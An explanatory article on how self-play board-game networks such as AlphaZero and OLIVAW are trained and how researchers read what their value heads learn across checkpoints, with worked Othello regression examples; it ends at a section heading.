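# What self-play board-game networks learn at different stages of training, and how it is read from them

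## How self-play networks are trained and what there is to read in them

A self-play network is a neural network that learns a board game from games a program plays against itself. Training starts from random weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output). The programmers supply the rules of the game, but no human games or advice on strategy. The best-known examples are from the company DeepMind. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Other groups have copied the design, including in the chess engine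 Leela Chess Zero and the Othello program OLIVAW, which was trained on free cloud computing (Norelli and Panconesi, *OLIVAW*, 2021).

Older chess programs scored a position with a formula that people had written and tuned, which gave points for things like each piece and a safe king. Anyone could read the program to see what it counted. A self-play network instead has millions of unlabelled weights, and any information they hold about corners, pieces or the centre of the board was learned during training. Researchers therefore save copies of the network at different stages and try to work out what each copy has learned.

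### One network, two outputs

The network is a single function:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, which the program feeds in as grids showing where each side's pieces stand. OLIVAW's input is just two 8×8 grids, one for each colour, and nothing in it marks a corner as special. The part of the network called the policy head outputs p, a probability for each possible move. Another part, the value head, outputs v, a number from -1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The two heads share the layers beneath them, so most of the computation is used by both.

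Leela Chess Zero's value head instead gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives a number on the same scale.

### How the search picks a move

During training the program does not simply play the move with the highest p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations. For each move a in a position s, the search keeps three numbers: the prior P(s, a), which is the policy head's probability for the move; the visit count N(s, a); and Q(s, a), the average of the evaluations found below that move so far. Each run through the tree, or simulation, starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest score:

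Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves b available in s, and c sets how strongly the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The resulting p gives the priors for the moves available there. The search then includes v in the average for each move on the path to that position, flipping its sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

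Suppose there are two legal moves and c is 1. The policy head gave the first a prior of 0.9 and the second 0.1. After 16 simulations, the first has 13 visits and an average value of 0.1, and the second has 3 visits and an average of 0.4. The first scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/14, about 0.36. The second scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 4/4, which is 0.5, so the next simulation follows the second move. If its average stays this high, visits will keep shifting towards it despite its lower prior.

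After the last simulation, the search turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. In the simplest case, π is each move's share of the visits. The program draws its move from π early in the game and later plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the priors of the current position so that the search also tries unlikely moves.

The search uses the same network but plays far better than the network alone. In a single pass, the network evaluates only the current position. The search applies it to hundreds of later positions, including those after the opponent's strongest replies, and uses the exact result when a line reaches the end of the game. Silver and colleagues add that averaging many evaluations tends to cancel the errors in individual ones. They measured the difference for the final AlphaGo Zero in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about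 75% of games. The raw network, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, and with search it was rated 5,185. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a gap in much smaller games too. In its experiments, AlphaZero quickly reached optimal play with search, but its policy network alone played sub-optimally.

Because π is usually better than p, the program can learn without a teacher by training the policy head to reproduce π. The network then produces in one pass something close to what took the search many evaluations to find. The next search starts from better priors and values, so it finds better moves again.

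### From finished games to new weights

Once a game ends, the program stores a record (s, π, z) for each position in it: the position, the search probabilities, and the final result z from the viewpoint of the player to move, which is -1, 0 or +1. Training draws random batches of these records and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss:

l = (z - v)² - πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The loss l measures how far the two outputs are from their targets.

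- (z - v)² is the squared error of the value head. If v was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, it is 0.8², or 0.64.
- πᵀ log p multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for it and adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, the term is smallest when p equals π. If the search put all its visits on one move and the network had given that move 0.1, the term is 2.3. At 0.5 it would be 0.7.
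- θ stands for all the weights and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. The constant c, which has nothing to do with the c in the search, is small (0.0001 in both AlphaGo Zero and OLIVAW). This term discourages large weights and so limits overfitting, where a network memorises its examples and does badly on new ones.

The value head is trained to predict the results of games the program plays against itself at its current strength, which can differ greatly from the results under perfect play. A small advantage that a strong player would convert into a win may barely affect the result between two beginners. An early and a late checkpoint can therefore evaluate the same position differently and both be accurate about the games they learned from.

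OLIVAW changes the training method in one respect. Norelli and Panconesi also trained it on positions that the search had explored heavily but the game never reached. These positions have no final result, so the value head's target for them is q, the search's earlier estimate. They reason that in a game full of mistakes, the final result is an almost random measure of an early position, while q misses whatever lies beyond the reach of the search. They took about half of their training positions from each source.

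### Checkpoints, generations and moving data

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known point in training. AlphaGo Zero saved one every 1,000 training steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. Each new checkpoint then played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced it as the generator of self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this match and always generates games with recent weights. OLIVAW kept it, and Norelli and Panconesi call each successful update a generation. A network that failed the match was trained further, so generation numbers count only successful updates, and generation 10 of 20 may not be halfway through the run.

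The table compares three training runs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained the AlphaZero chess networks in the table for a million steps in order to study them in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

| Program | Game | Simulations per move | Source of training positions | When new weights take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 1,600 | last 500,000 games | after winning over 55% of 400 games |
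| AlphaZero | chess | 800 | last 1 million positions | every 1,000 steps, with no match |
| OLIVAW | Othello | 100, later 200, then 400 | last two generations, rising to last five | after winning a 40-game match clearly |

In all three, the training data change along with the network. The network first learns from positions produced by nearly random play. As play improves, positions from later games replace these in the store. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, compares this to a school curriculum that runs from easy to hard, and credits it with much of the method's speed. It also makes checkpoints harder to compare, because they differ both in how long they have trained and in what they have trained on. OLIVAW's loss, for instance, fell in steps, one at each change of generation, which Norelli and Panconesi attribute to better games entering the data.

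Experimenters may also change the training procedure during a run. To save computing time, OLIVAW ended most early self-play games by resignation once the estimated value of the position fell low enough. Generation 14 then lost a series to the Italian champion, Alessandro Di Mattei, and analysis showed that it had made mistakes in the last few moves of games it was winning. Norelli and Panconesi let all later self-play games run to the end, and generation 18 beat Di Mattei 4-0. If the two generations judge endgames differently, the cause could be longer training or the additional endgame positions in the training data, and a single run is not enough to tell which.

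McGrath and colleagues partly address the problem by testing every checkpoint on the same positions from human games. But the checkpoints may still differ in how much training they have had on those positions, which can affect their accuracy. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, checked AlphaZero's value head on every legal position of noughts and crosses and found the largest errors in positions that training had rarely or never visited, although the full program, with its search, played the game perfectly.

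### The games

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and those enemy discs then flip. A player with no such move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

A disc in a corner can never flip, because no line passes through a corner with a square on either side of it. A corner disc also helps protect the discs next to it. The three squares that touch an empty corner are risky because a disc there can give the opponent something to flip, and so a way to take the corner. Mobility, the number of legal moves a player has, matters because a player who runs short of moves may have to play on one of these risky squares.

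In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of six-sided cells. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones never move, and a game cannot end in a draw. A bridge is a pair of one player's stones with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can still connect the stones by taking the other. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which examines AlphaZero on a 9×9 Hex board, includes the bridge among the concepts taught to beginners.

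The usual chess piece values are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen. The king has no value, since losing it loses the game. Material is the total value of one side's pieces, or the difference between the two sides' totals. The piece values are a human rule of thumb and are not in the rules that AlphaZero received.

### Four meanings of "what the network values"

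The phrase can refer to the reward, the result that training aims at. The rules of the game fix the reward, and it is the same for every checkpoint. A win counts as +1 whether it came through the corners or the centre. OLIVAW never received a reward for taking a corner, although Norelli and Panconesi found that the crucial moves of its early generations were mostly in the corners.

The value head's output for a position, v, is the network's learned evaluation of that position. A researcher can get v for any position at any checkpoint by feeding the position to the network, and the number needs no interpretation.

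People often have a third thing in mind, the features that explain the number v, such as corners, mobility or material. Each of these features is a concept, a named function of the position that a person has defined. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict v from sets of chess concepts, and found that material was important early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. This result depends partly on which concepts were included.

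The last thing to read is which moves the program prefers, either as probabilities from the policy head or as visit counts after a search. These preferences can disagree with the value head. Grupen and colleagues point out that the loss corrects each output against its own target and has no term that makes the two consistent. In noughts and crosses, they found positions where the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Sandmann and colleagues report a related disagreement in Leela Chess Zero. They collected chess puzzles in which the right move ranks first at some middle layer of the network but not in the final policy. In 97.0% of these, the value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy chose. Inferring the value head's evaluation from the chosen move would therefore usually have given the wrong ranking in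 these puzzles, although the comparison favours the value head, which evaluates boards on which the move has already been made.

Of the four, only the explanatory features cannot be read directly. Suppose an Othello player takes a corner and the estimate for that player rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The same move also flips several discs, changes both sides' mobility and removes a threat. The output does not show how much of the rise came from the corner and how much from each of the other changes. Inspecting the network's weights does not show this either. The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied has about 95 million weights, and none of them is labelled with a concept.

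## Describing the evaluation as a list of features and weights

In some programs every weight has a name, and the evaluation can be read straight from the list. The simplest example in Othello is the position-weighted piece counter. It gives each square a number and adds up the numbers for the squares the two sides hold:

f(b) = Σ wᵢ bᵢ

The sum runs over the 64 squares, where wᵢ is the weight of square i and bᵢ is +1 if the square has a black disc, -1 if it has a white one and 0 if it is empty. Black wants f to be high and White wants it to be low. A program that uses the formula without deeper search tries each legal move, computes f for the resulting board and plays the move with the best score.

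Researchers often test Othello programs against one particular set of handmade weights. *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* (Jaśkowski, 2014) credits these weights to Yoshioka and colleagues. The table gives the weights for the top left quarter of the board, and the other three quarters mirror it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | -0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | -0.25 | -0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
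| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The corner, A1, is worth as much as 100 discs in the middle of the board. The lowest weights are on the three squares that touch it: B1 and A2 on the edge, which Othello players call C-squares, and B2 on the diagonal, which they call an X-square.

Even here, the value of a move can differ from the weight of the square played, because the move also flips discs. Suppose White has discs on B1 and C1, Black has one on D1, and Black plays A1. The new corner disc adds 1.00. The two flipped discs go from -1 to +1, so B1 contributes 2 × -0.25 and C1 contributes 2 × 0.10. In total, f rises by 0.70. B1 is dangerous only while the corner is empty, but the formula still counts Black's disc there as -0.25, because a single weight per square cannot depend on what is on the neighbouring squares.

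### Learned weights in Othello

A program can also find the weights itself. In temporal-difference learning, the program plays against itself, and after each move it shifts its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one. (AlphaZero's value head, by contrast, learns directly from the final result.) Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2009), in *Coevolutionary Temporal Difference Learning for Othello*, give the update for a piece counter whose output passes through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from -1 to +1:

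Δwᵢ = α (P′ - P)(1 - P²) bᵢ

P is the estimate before the move, and P′ is the estimate after it, or the actual result if the game is over. α is the learning rate, 0.01 in the experiments. If P is 0.2 and P′ is 0.5, the weight of every square with a black disc rises by 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.96, about 0.003. The weight of every square with a white disc falls by the same amount, and empty squares keep their weights. One update therefore gives equal credit to every black disc. A square's weight becomes distinct only over many games, if the side that holds the square tends to win.

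The main alternative is co-evolution, which keeps a population of weight tables, plays them against one another and builds the next population from altered copies of the best ones. Lucas and Runarsson (2006), in *Temporal Difference Learning Versus Co-Evolution for Acquiring Othello Position Evaluation*, compared the two methods and found that temporal-difference learning was much faster, but well-tuned co-evolution could reach better play. To work well, co-evolution had to average each new table with its parent. The best table it produced clearly beat a standard hand-made one. Szubert and colleagues report that, in this and related work, temporal-difference learning settles within several hundred games and doesn't improve with more. The final weights therefore depend on the training method as well as the game, even when the formula is the same.

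Lucas reports in *Learning to Play Othello with N-Tuple Systems* that a high value for the corners tends to be learned first, and that this is easy to see by following the weights of a piece counter during training. The update rule may explain this order. A corner disc never flips, so once a player takes a corner, every later update in that game credits it to the same side. Discs elsewhere change colour repeatedly, so much of their credit cancels out.

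Networks seem to learn later that the squares next to the corner are dangerous. *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello* (Leouski, 1995) describes an earlier network, built by other researchers, that trained for 30,000 games on raw board positions. It quickly learned that corners were important but was poor at protecting them, and it often took X-squares, the squares diagonally next to the corners, early in the game. This order makes sense for temporal-difference learning because the harm from taking an X-square usually comes some moves later, when the opponent takes the corner. The network can lower its estimate after an X-square move only once it gives a low value to positions where the opponent holds a corner.

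In *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, Leouski and Utgoff (1996) trained small networks by self-play for about 15,000 games, then tried to recover a table of weights for the board's squares from them. Their strongest design blended three sub-networks, for the opening, middle game and endgame, according to the number of discs on the board. It won more than 75% of its test games against Wystan, a program with hand-designed features such as mobility. A plain network with one hidden layer lost more than 60% of its games.

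To read the blended network, Leouski and Utgoff approximated each sub-network with a polynomial in the contents of the squares. A first-order coefficient gives the contribution of a single square, much like a weight in a piece counter. A second-order coefficient gives the extra effect of two squares together. In all three sub-networks, the first-order coefficients were high for corners and strongly negative for X-squares, roughly like the hand-made table. The penalty for X-squares shrank from the opening to the endgame, which they attributed to the smaller chance of losing a corner on a fuller board. This change occurs over the course of a game in a fully trained network, so it does not show how the weights changed during training.

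The coefficients for mobility were much less clear. The network played as if it used mobility, but Leouski and Utgoff could not find the concept by inspecting the weights. They suggested that a network that prefers discs near the centre and avoids discs further out may instead get better mobility as a side effect. Parts of the opening sub-network did favour staying inside the central 16 squares. They also found some evidence for mobility itself, since the network gave a clearly higher value to a position where Black could still move to C1 than to one where C1 was already taken. Because central play and mobility are so closely linked, a weight that seems to measure one can easily reflect the other.

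Leouski tested a single network of this type after every ten training games, in 60 games against Wystan. Average performance rose for about 3,500 games and then levelled off, but the number of wins could change by ten or more from one test to the next. The blended design was steadier, but comparing checkpoints of a single network can mislead because the weights from any one checkpoint may reflect a temporary swing.

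Chong, Tan and White (2005), in *Observing the evolution of neural networks learning to play the game*, co-evolved Othello networks that served as the evaluation in an ordinary game-tree search. They compared the networks, as these evolved, with computer players that used fixed strategies. Lucas reports that their network had 5,900 weights and evolved over about 100,000 games. A network like this has no table of squares to read, so games against players with known strategies are one way to study what it has learned.

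A formula that scores pairs of squares fixes part of the problem with B1, because it can treat a disc there differently when A1 is empty. Jaśkowski built an evaluator from every straight pair of adjacent squares, with a separate value for each of the nine ways to fill a pair. Mirrored pairs share their values, so the evaluator needs only 288 weights. It scored about 96% against the hand-made table when both sides made a random move 10% of the time. Evolution had selected the weights for success against that same opponent, so the score does not measure general strength. Lines of three squares did no better than pairs, and lines of four did worse.

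### Equal strength with different formulas

Weighted sums are still used for games that have attracted little research. In *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess*, O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues (2026) studied a chess variant played on three stacked boards of 12 × 8 squares. One program learned the weights of 40 features from 22,000 self-play games. The features included counts of each type of piece, of pieces frozen by an enemy basilisk and of pieces near the king. Another program used only 14 piece values, which the same group had evolved in earlier work.

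Both programs searched two moves deep, so only the evaluation differed. They played 1,000 games against each other, of which 576 had a winner. The 40-feature program won 50.3% of those (95% confidence interval 46.3% to 54.4%), so the match found no difference in strength. Against an opponent that used hand-made piece values, the evolved program won 74.3% of the games that had a winner, while the 40-feature program won 60.1%.

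An even match is therefore poor evidence that two programs give weight to the same features. Only one of these evaluations had explicit terms for frozen pieces and king safety. O'Connor and colleagues report the match results but not the learned weights, which would also need careful interpretation. The program did not put the raw feature values on a common scale, so a feature could have a large weight simply because its values are small.

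### Fitting a formula to AlphaZero's value head

For a deep network, researchers can look for a short formula that gives nearly the same output. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero's chess value head, with the formula

v̂ = tanh(wᵀc + b)

c is a list of concept values for the position, such as a lead of two pawns. w is the list of weights, and wᵀc multiplies each concept by its weight and adds up the results. b is a constant, and tanh keeps the prediction v̂ in the same range as the value head's output v. For each checkpoint, they chose w and b to make the average of |v̂ - v| as small as possible on 100,000 positions. They then tested the formula on 30,000 others. The target is the checkpoint's own evaluation, so a good fit means that the formula predicts the network well. The network itself may still be wrong about the position.

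The fit used absolute error because squared error gave piece weights that were systematically too low, probably because squaring gives a few large errors too much influence. For instance, in the middle of an exchange, one side may be a queen ahead but about to lose its own. The piece count predicts a value near +1, while the value head may correctly give something near 0. An error of 1.0 counts ten times as much as an error of 0.1 under the absolute measure, and 100 times as much under the squared measure. A squared-error fit can reduce such large errors by lowering the queen's weight, but it then predicts ordinary positions less well.

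In the first version of the experiment, c contained only the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. McGrath and colleagues left out positions where all five differences were zero. Dividing the fitted weights by the weight of a pawn lets us compare them with the usual piece values. If a pawn had a weight of 0.15 and a knight 0.45, the knight would be worth three pawns, and a player with an extra knight and one pawn fewer would get a prediction of tanh(0.30), or 0.29. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted values were close to the conventional ones. No one had given AlphaZero those values, so this is good evidence that they describe something about the game and aren't just a human habit.

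Tomašev and colleagues had already used piece-count differences in this way in 2020, in a study of AlphaZero under changes to the chess rules proposed by former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The weights summarise what each piece contributes under the rules in force, so piece values can differ between rule sets. Because these values are expressed in pawns, they also depend on the pawn's own weight. If a rule change doubled the pawn's weight and left the knight's unchanged, the knight's value would drop from 3 pawns to 1.5, even though the knight was just as useful as before. A fair comparison between rule sets therefore needs the fitted weights as well as the ratios.

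In a second version, McGrath and colleagues replaced the piece counts with six broader scores from the chess engine Stockfish 8: material, mobility, king safety, threats (attacks on enemy pieces), space (room behind a player's own lines) and imbalance (adjustments for particular combinations of pieces). They divided each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies across positions. Each weight is then the amount the prediction changes, before tanh is applied, when that score rises by one standard deviation.

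In a run of a million training steps, material was the first feature to receive a substantial weight, from about step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about step 32,000. Space came late, and its weight stayed comparatively low. The network's piece values were not accurate until step 128,000. A network can apparently learn that more material is better long before it learns how much each piece is worth.

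These step numbers are approximate, and their order is more informative than their exact values. They come from curves that rise gradually, and elsewhere in the paper McGrath and colleagues describe mobility as entering the evaluation together with material, between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. They also warn that the timing of their results depends on training settings, such as how often the self-play games switch to newer weights.

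Imbalance received a small negative weight, but this does not show that AlphaZero rates positions with good combinations of pieces lower. McGrath and colleagues found that imbalance added almost nothing to the prediction. Stockfish's scores also overlap, since its material score includes adjustments for where the pieces stand as well as how many there are. When features overlap, even the sign of a small weight may reflect only how the fit happened to divide the credit among them.

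### When very different weights fit equally well

In Othello, for example, a stable disc is one that the opponent can no longer flip. Corner discs are stable and usually make some of their neighbours stable too. Suppose that in a set of test positions, players have exactly three stable discs for each corner they hold, including the corner disc. Both features below are the player's total minus the opponent's, and the last column is an invented value-head output.

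| Corners | Stable discs | v |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | -3 | -0.54 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.83 |

The formula tanh(0.6 × corners) reproduces the last column exactly, and a reader would conclude that the network values corners and ignores other stable discs. But tanh(0.2 × stable discs) is just as accurate and suggests the opposite. The formula tanh(1.2 × corners - 0.2 × stable discs) also fits exactly, and it makes stable discs appear harmful. Any pair of weights works as long as the corner weight plus three times the stable-disc weight equals 0.6. A million more positions with the same ratio of stable discs to corners would not help choose between them.

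Only positions that break the pattern can do that. A player might hold a corner with no other stable discs, or a corner and the next six squares along the edge, which makes seven stable discs. The three formulas now disagree:

| Position | 0.6 × corners | 0.2 × stable discs | 1.2 × corners - 0.2 × stable discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner alone | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Corner and six edge discs | 0.54 | 0.89 | -0.20 |

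If the network's value for the lone corner is 0.20, the stable-disc formula is the best of the three. In real data the two features are never perfectly correlated, so the fit produces a single set of weights. But if 99% of the positions follow the pattern, the other 1% determine how the credit is divided between the features, and a few unusual positions among them can change both weights considerably while barely changing the overall error.

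Statisticians often deal with this by adding a penalty for large weights. The penalty selects one answer, but the choice has little to do with the network. Among the weights that fit the first table perfectly, those with the smallest sum of squares are 0.06 for corners and 0.18 for stable discs. If the researcher first divides each feature by its standard deviation, the same penalty gives 0.30 and 0.10. The corner weight is now five times as large, although the network and the positions are the same.

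### Other choices that change the weights

The problem is worse when one of the related features is missing. Suppose the network uses 0.2 × stable discs and gives corners no separate weight. A researcher who includes only corners will get a corner weight of 0.6, because each corner brings three stable discs with it. The formula will predict well but wrongly suggest that the network values corners themselves. In chess, the weight for mobility could also reflect anything that tends to come with active pieces and is absent from the six Stockfish scores.

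Testing every checkpoint on the same positions removes part of this difficulty. The relationships between the features are then fixed, so a change in the fitted weights must come from a change in the network's output. However, a rise in a feature's weight does not prove that the network has begun to use that feature. The network may have learned something else that often occurs alongside it.

Scale causes a different kind of confusion. Vuurboom (2008), in *Learning Othello using Neuroevolution and Temporal Difference Learning*, used a test opponent with this evaluation:

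10 × (own corners - opponent's corners) + (own moves - opponent's moves) / (own moves + opponent's moves)

The mobility term can only lie between -1 and +1, so an extra corner outweighs any possible advantage in mobility. If the programmer expressed mobility as a percentage and changed its weight from 1 to 0.01, the program would still choose the same moves. Dividing by the standard deviation, as McGrath and colleagues did, makes weights comparable in one sense, but it also makes them depend on how often a feature varies. Few players hold a corner early in the game, so corners could receive a small standardised weight in a set of opening positions even if holding one were always decisive. Both the effect of one extra corner and the effect of a typical difference in corners are worth reporting.

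The overall size of the weights also tends to grow during training, because a small advantage decides more games between strong players than between beginners. If every weight doubles between two checkpoints, the network's evaluations have become more confident, but the relative importance of the features has not changed. To show that mobility has become more important relative to corners, one has to compare the ratio of their weights at the two checkpoints.

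Using a single set of weights for the whole game can hide large effects. In Othello, having many discs in the middle game often gives the opponent more moves, while at the end the disc count decides the result. A network's evaluation might fall by 0.02 for each extra disc in the middle game and rise by 0.02 for each in the endgame. A single weight fitted to both phases could come out near zero, as if the number of discs had no effect on the evaluation. Stockfish's scores already adjust for the phase of the game, and Leouski and Utgoff's X-square coefficients show why a similar adjustment makes sense in Othello.

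Finally, the choice of positions affects the fitted weights. Experienced players usually avoid giving away a piece for nothing, so the human games that McGrath and colleagues used probably contain few positions with a large material lead and no compensation. Using each checkpoint's own games would test the network on the kinds of positions it reaches in play, but the relationships between features would then change from one checkpoint to the next. The two approaches measure different things, and a study with enough computing time can use both.

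### Designing the regression for Othello checkpoints

To study how the weights of corners, the centre and mobility changed across a series of Othello checkpoints, such as the generations of OLIVAW, a researcher could reasonably start with the formula of McGrath and colleagues. The table below gives examples of suitable features. Each is the value for the player to move minus the value for the opponent, except where the table gives a ratio.

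| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Corners | Discs in the four corners |
| X-squares | Discs diagonally next to an empty corner |
| C-squares | Discs beside an empty corner, along the edge |
| Centre | Discs on the central 16 squares |
| Mobility | Difference in legal moves, divided by the total for both sides |
| Other stable discs | Discs that can never flip, leaving out the corners |
| Disc count | All discs on the board |

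The definitions of X-squares and C-squares require the corner to be empty because a taken corner removes most of the danger. Without the last two features, the weights for corners and the centre would also reflect stability and having more discs. In the opening, the centre feature equals the disc count until someone plays outside the central 16 squares, so no regression can separate their effects.

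Most of the positions should come from a fixed collection that mixes games by early, middle and late checkpoints with games by strong players. The researcher should add constructed positions in which related features don't occur together: corners without other stable discs, good mobility with few discs in the centre, and a strong centre with poor mobility. Rotated and reflected copies of a position should count as one. All positions from the same game should go into either the fitting set or the test set, because consecutive positions are so similar that splitting a game between the two would make the test too easy.

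Fitting the weights separately for the opening, middle game and endgame, about 20 moves each, would reveal changes that averaging over the phases would hide. The number of discs conveniently marks the phases, though Leouski and Utgoff point out that it fails when play has filled one side of the board and barely touched the other. The standard deviations used for scaling should come from the fixed collection and stay the same for every checkpoint.

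Before looking at any network, the researcher should run the method on an evaluator whose weights are known. Vuurboom's formula, multiplied by a small constant and passed through tanh, would work. The regression should give a corner weight ten times the mobility weight and nearly zero for everything else. If it does not, something is wrong with the features or the positions. Running the regression on the untrained network is also a useful check, since any pattern in the resulting weights did not come from learning.

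Each weight also needs an uncertainty range, which the researcher can estimate by repeating the fit many times on random selections of whole games. Checking nearby checkpoints can rule out a temporary swing in the weight. Separate training runs would show whether the order in which the concepts appear is typical.

Reporting how well the formula predicts the value head's output on the test positions is just as important. If it does little better than always guessing the same number, its weights are not worth interpreting. Researchers can also test the weights by removing one feature at a time and refitting the rest. In the example with three stable discs per corner, the formula would predict exactly as well without the corner feature, so the researcher would know that the corner weight could not be taken at face value.

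## Where the decisive moves fall: corners and centre in Othello

Norelli and Panconesi's evidence about corners and the centre comes from maps of where the crucial moves of each OLIVAW generation fell on the board, not from a formula fitted to OLIVAW's evaluation. In early generations these moves were mostly in the corners, and in later ones they were nearer the centre. The shift could reflect a change in what the network values, but a network that gave corners the same value throughout could also produce these maps.

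### The training run

OLIVAW's results come from a single 30-day run, which produced 20 generations and about 50,000 self-play games. Each generation played about 2,500 games, a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's number. Nineteen people helped generate the games by running the program from their own Google accounts. *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli's doctoral thesis (2023), describes the run in detail.

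To measure progress, Norelli and Panconesi had four generations play anonymously on OthelloQuest, a website that top human players also use. Each generation ran 400 search simulations per move and received a rating based on 50 games. Three generations also played in-person matches against Di Mattei and the former world champion Michele Borassi.

| Generation | OthelloQuest rating | Match in person |
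|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,557 | |
| 12 | 1,687 | |
| 14 | | Lost to Di Mattei (1 win, 2 draws, 2 losses) |
| 16 | 2,074 | |
| 18 | | Beat Di Mattei 4-0 |
| 20 | 2,100 | Lost to Borassi 2-1 |

All four generations on OthelloQuest used the same amount of search, so the higher ratings reflect better networks. Most of the gain came between generations 12 and 16, and the last four generations added only 26 points.

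Generation 20 also played in a tournament against Edax, one of the strongest open-source Othello programs. OLIVAW scored 56.5 points out of 70 and the strongest version of Edax scored 54.5, although Edax narrowly won the ten games between them. OLIVAW ran 10,000 simulations per move, while Edax examined about two million positions, so OLIVAW's evaluation was good enough to make up for far less search.

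### The map of crucial moves

Norelli and Panconesi discuss the map only briefly. They write that early generations "correctly but naively" place great weight on taking corners, as human beginners do, and that later ones give more weight to less obvious squares in the middle of the board. They give no data from beginners' games, so the comparison with beginners is informal.

According to the caption, OLIVAW also shifts its "attention" towards the centre. The quotation marks are in the original, and the word is figurative, because OLIVAW is a convolutional network without an attention mechanism, the component of a transformer that passes information between squares.

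Neither the paper nor the thesis defines a crucial move. The most likely definition comes from a measurement that both works report just before the map, the largest value drop in a game. If V(t) is the network's estimate after move t, always for the same player, the largest drop is

D = max over t of [V(t-1) - V(t)]

The crucial move would be the one that caused the largest drop in the network's estimate. If the estimate for Black runs 0.3, 0.2, -0.5, -0.4, the crucial move is the one that took it from 0.2 to -0.5, a drop of 0.7. Norelli explains that a good network's estimate should change little from one move to the next, so a big drop suggests that the network failed to predict a very unfavourable move. The largest drops became smaller over the generations, which he takes as a sign of improvement.

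Other definitions would produce different maps. Suppose Black plays B2, diagonally next to an empty corner, and White replies by taking the corner at A1. If the estimate for Black falls after White's reply, the value-drop definition marks A1. A definition based on the losing player's mistake would mark B2. One based on perfect play would mark the move that turned a won position into a lost one, which may have come much earlier.

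If the map does use value drops, it shows where play was surprising given the network's earlier estimates. Until the game ends, a value drop is the gap between successive estimates that temporal-difference learning is designed to reduce. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which presents a way to choose past examples for training, uses the size of this gap to measure how surprising a step was.

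On move 43 of his last game against OLIVAW, Borassi played C1, a counter-intuitive move that Norelli calls the only way to avoid defeat. OLIVAW's estimate of its own chances fell sharply, and Norelli concludes that the program had not predicted the move. The drop isn't evidence that OLIVAW rated C1 as an especially valuable square, and the same applies to a drop after a corner move.

### How the map can shift while a corner's value stays the same

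In an invented game, White makes a strong central move on move 14 and takes a corner eight moves later. The table shows two networks' estimates for Black. For simplicity, the estimates stay the same between these two moves.

| | Early network | Late network |
|---|---|---|
| Before move 14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After White's central move (14) | 0.11 | -0.61 |
| After White takes the corner (22) | -0.70 | -0.70 |
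| Largest drop | 0.81, at the corner | 0.81, in the centre |

A map of the largest drops would mark the corner for the early network and a central square for the late one. Yet both networks rate Black's position at 0.20 if White never gets the corner and -0.70 if White does, a difference of 0.90.

The difference lies in how likely the loss is after move 14. The early network's estimate corresponds to a 10% chance:

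0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (-0.70) = 0.11

The late network's estimate corresponds to a 90% chance:

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × (-0.70) = -0.61

Both estimates could be accurate for games at the program's strength at the time, since a weak player might find the way to the corner only one time in ten. As play improves, the central move becomes a much better predictor of the loss, so more of the drop in the estimate comes at that move. The late network's estimate would not fall at move 14 if losing the corner did not hurt Black's chances.

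The map can also stay the same when the value of a corner changes, because it shows only where the largest drops occurred, not their size. Suppose another network's estimate for Black is 0.11 before White takes the corner and -0.19 after. The drop is now only 0.30, but if it is still the largest in the game, the map marks the same square.

Earlier research makes anticipation a plausible explanation for OLIVAW's maps. If a network valued corners but often took X-squares, like the one Leouski described, its estimate of its position would drop sharply when it lost a corner. As it learned what leads to that loss, the drop should move to earlier positions. But the published maps do not include the estimates needed to check whether this happened in OLIVAW.

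### Other reasons for the shift

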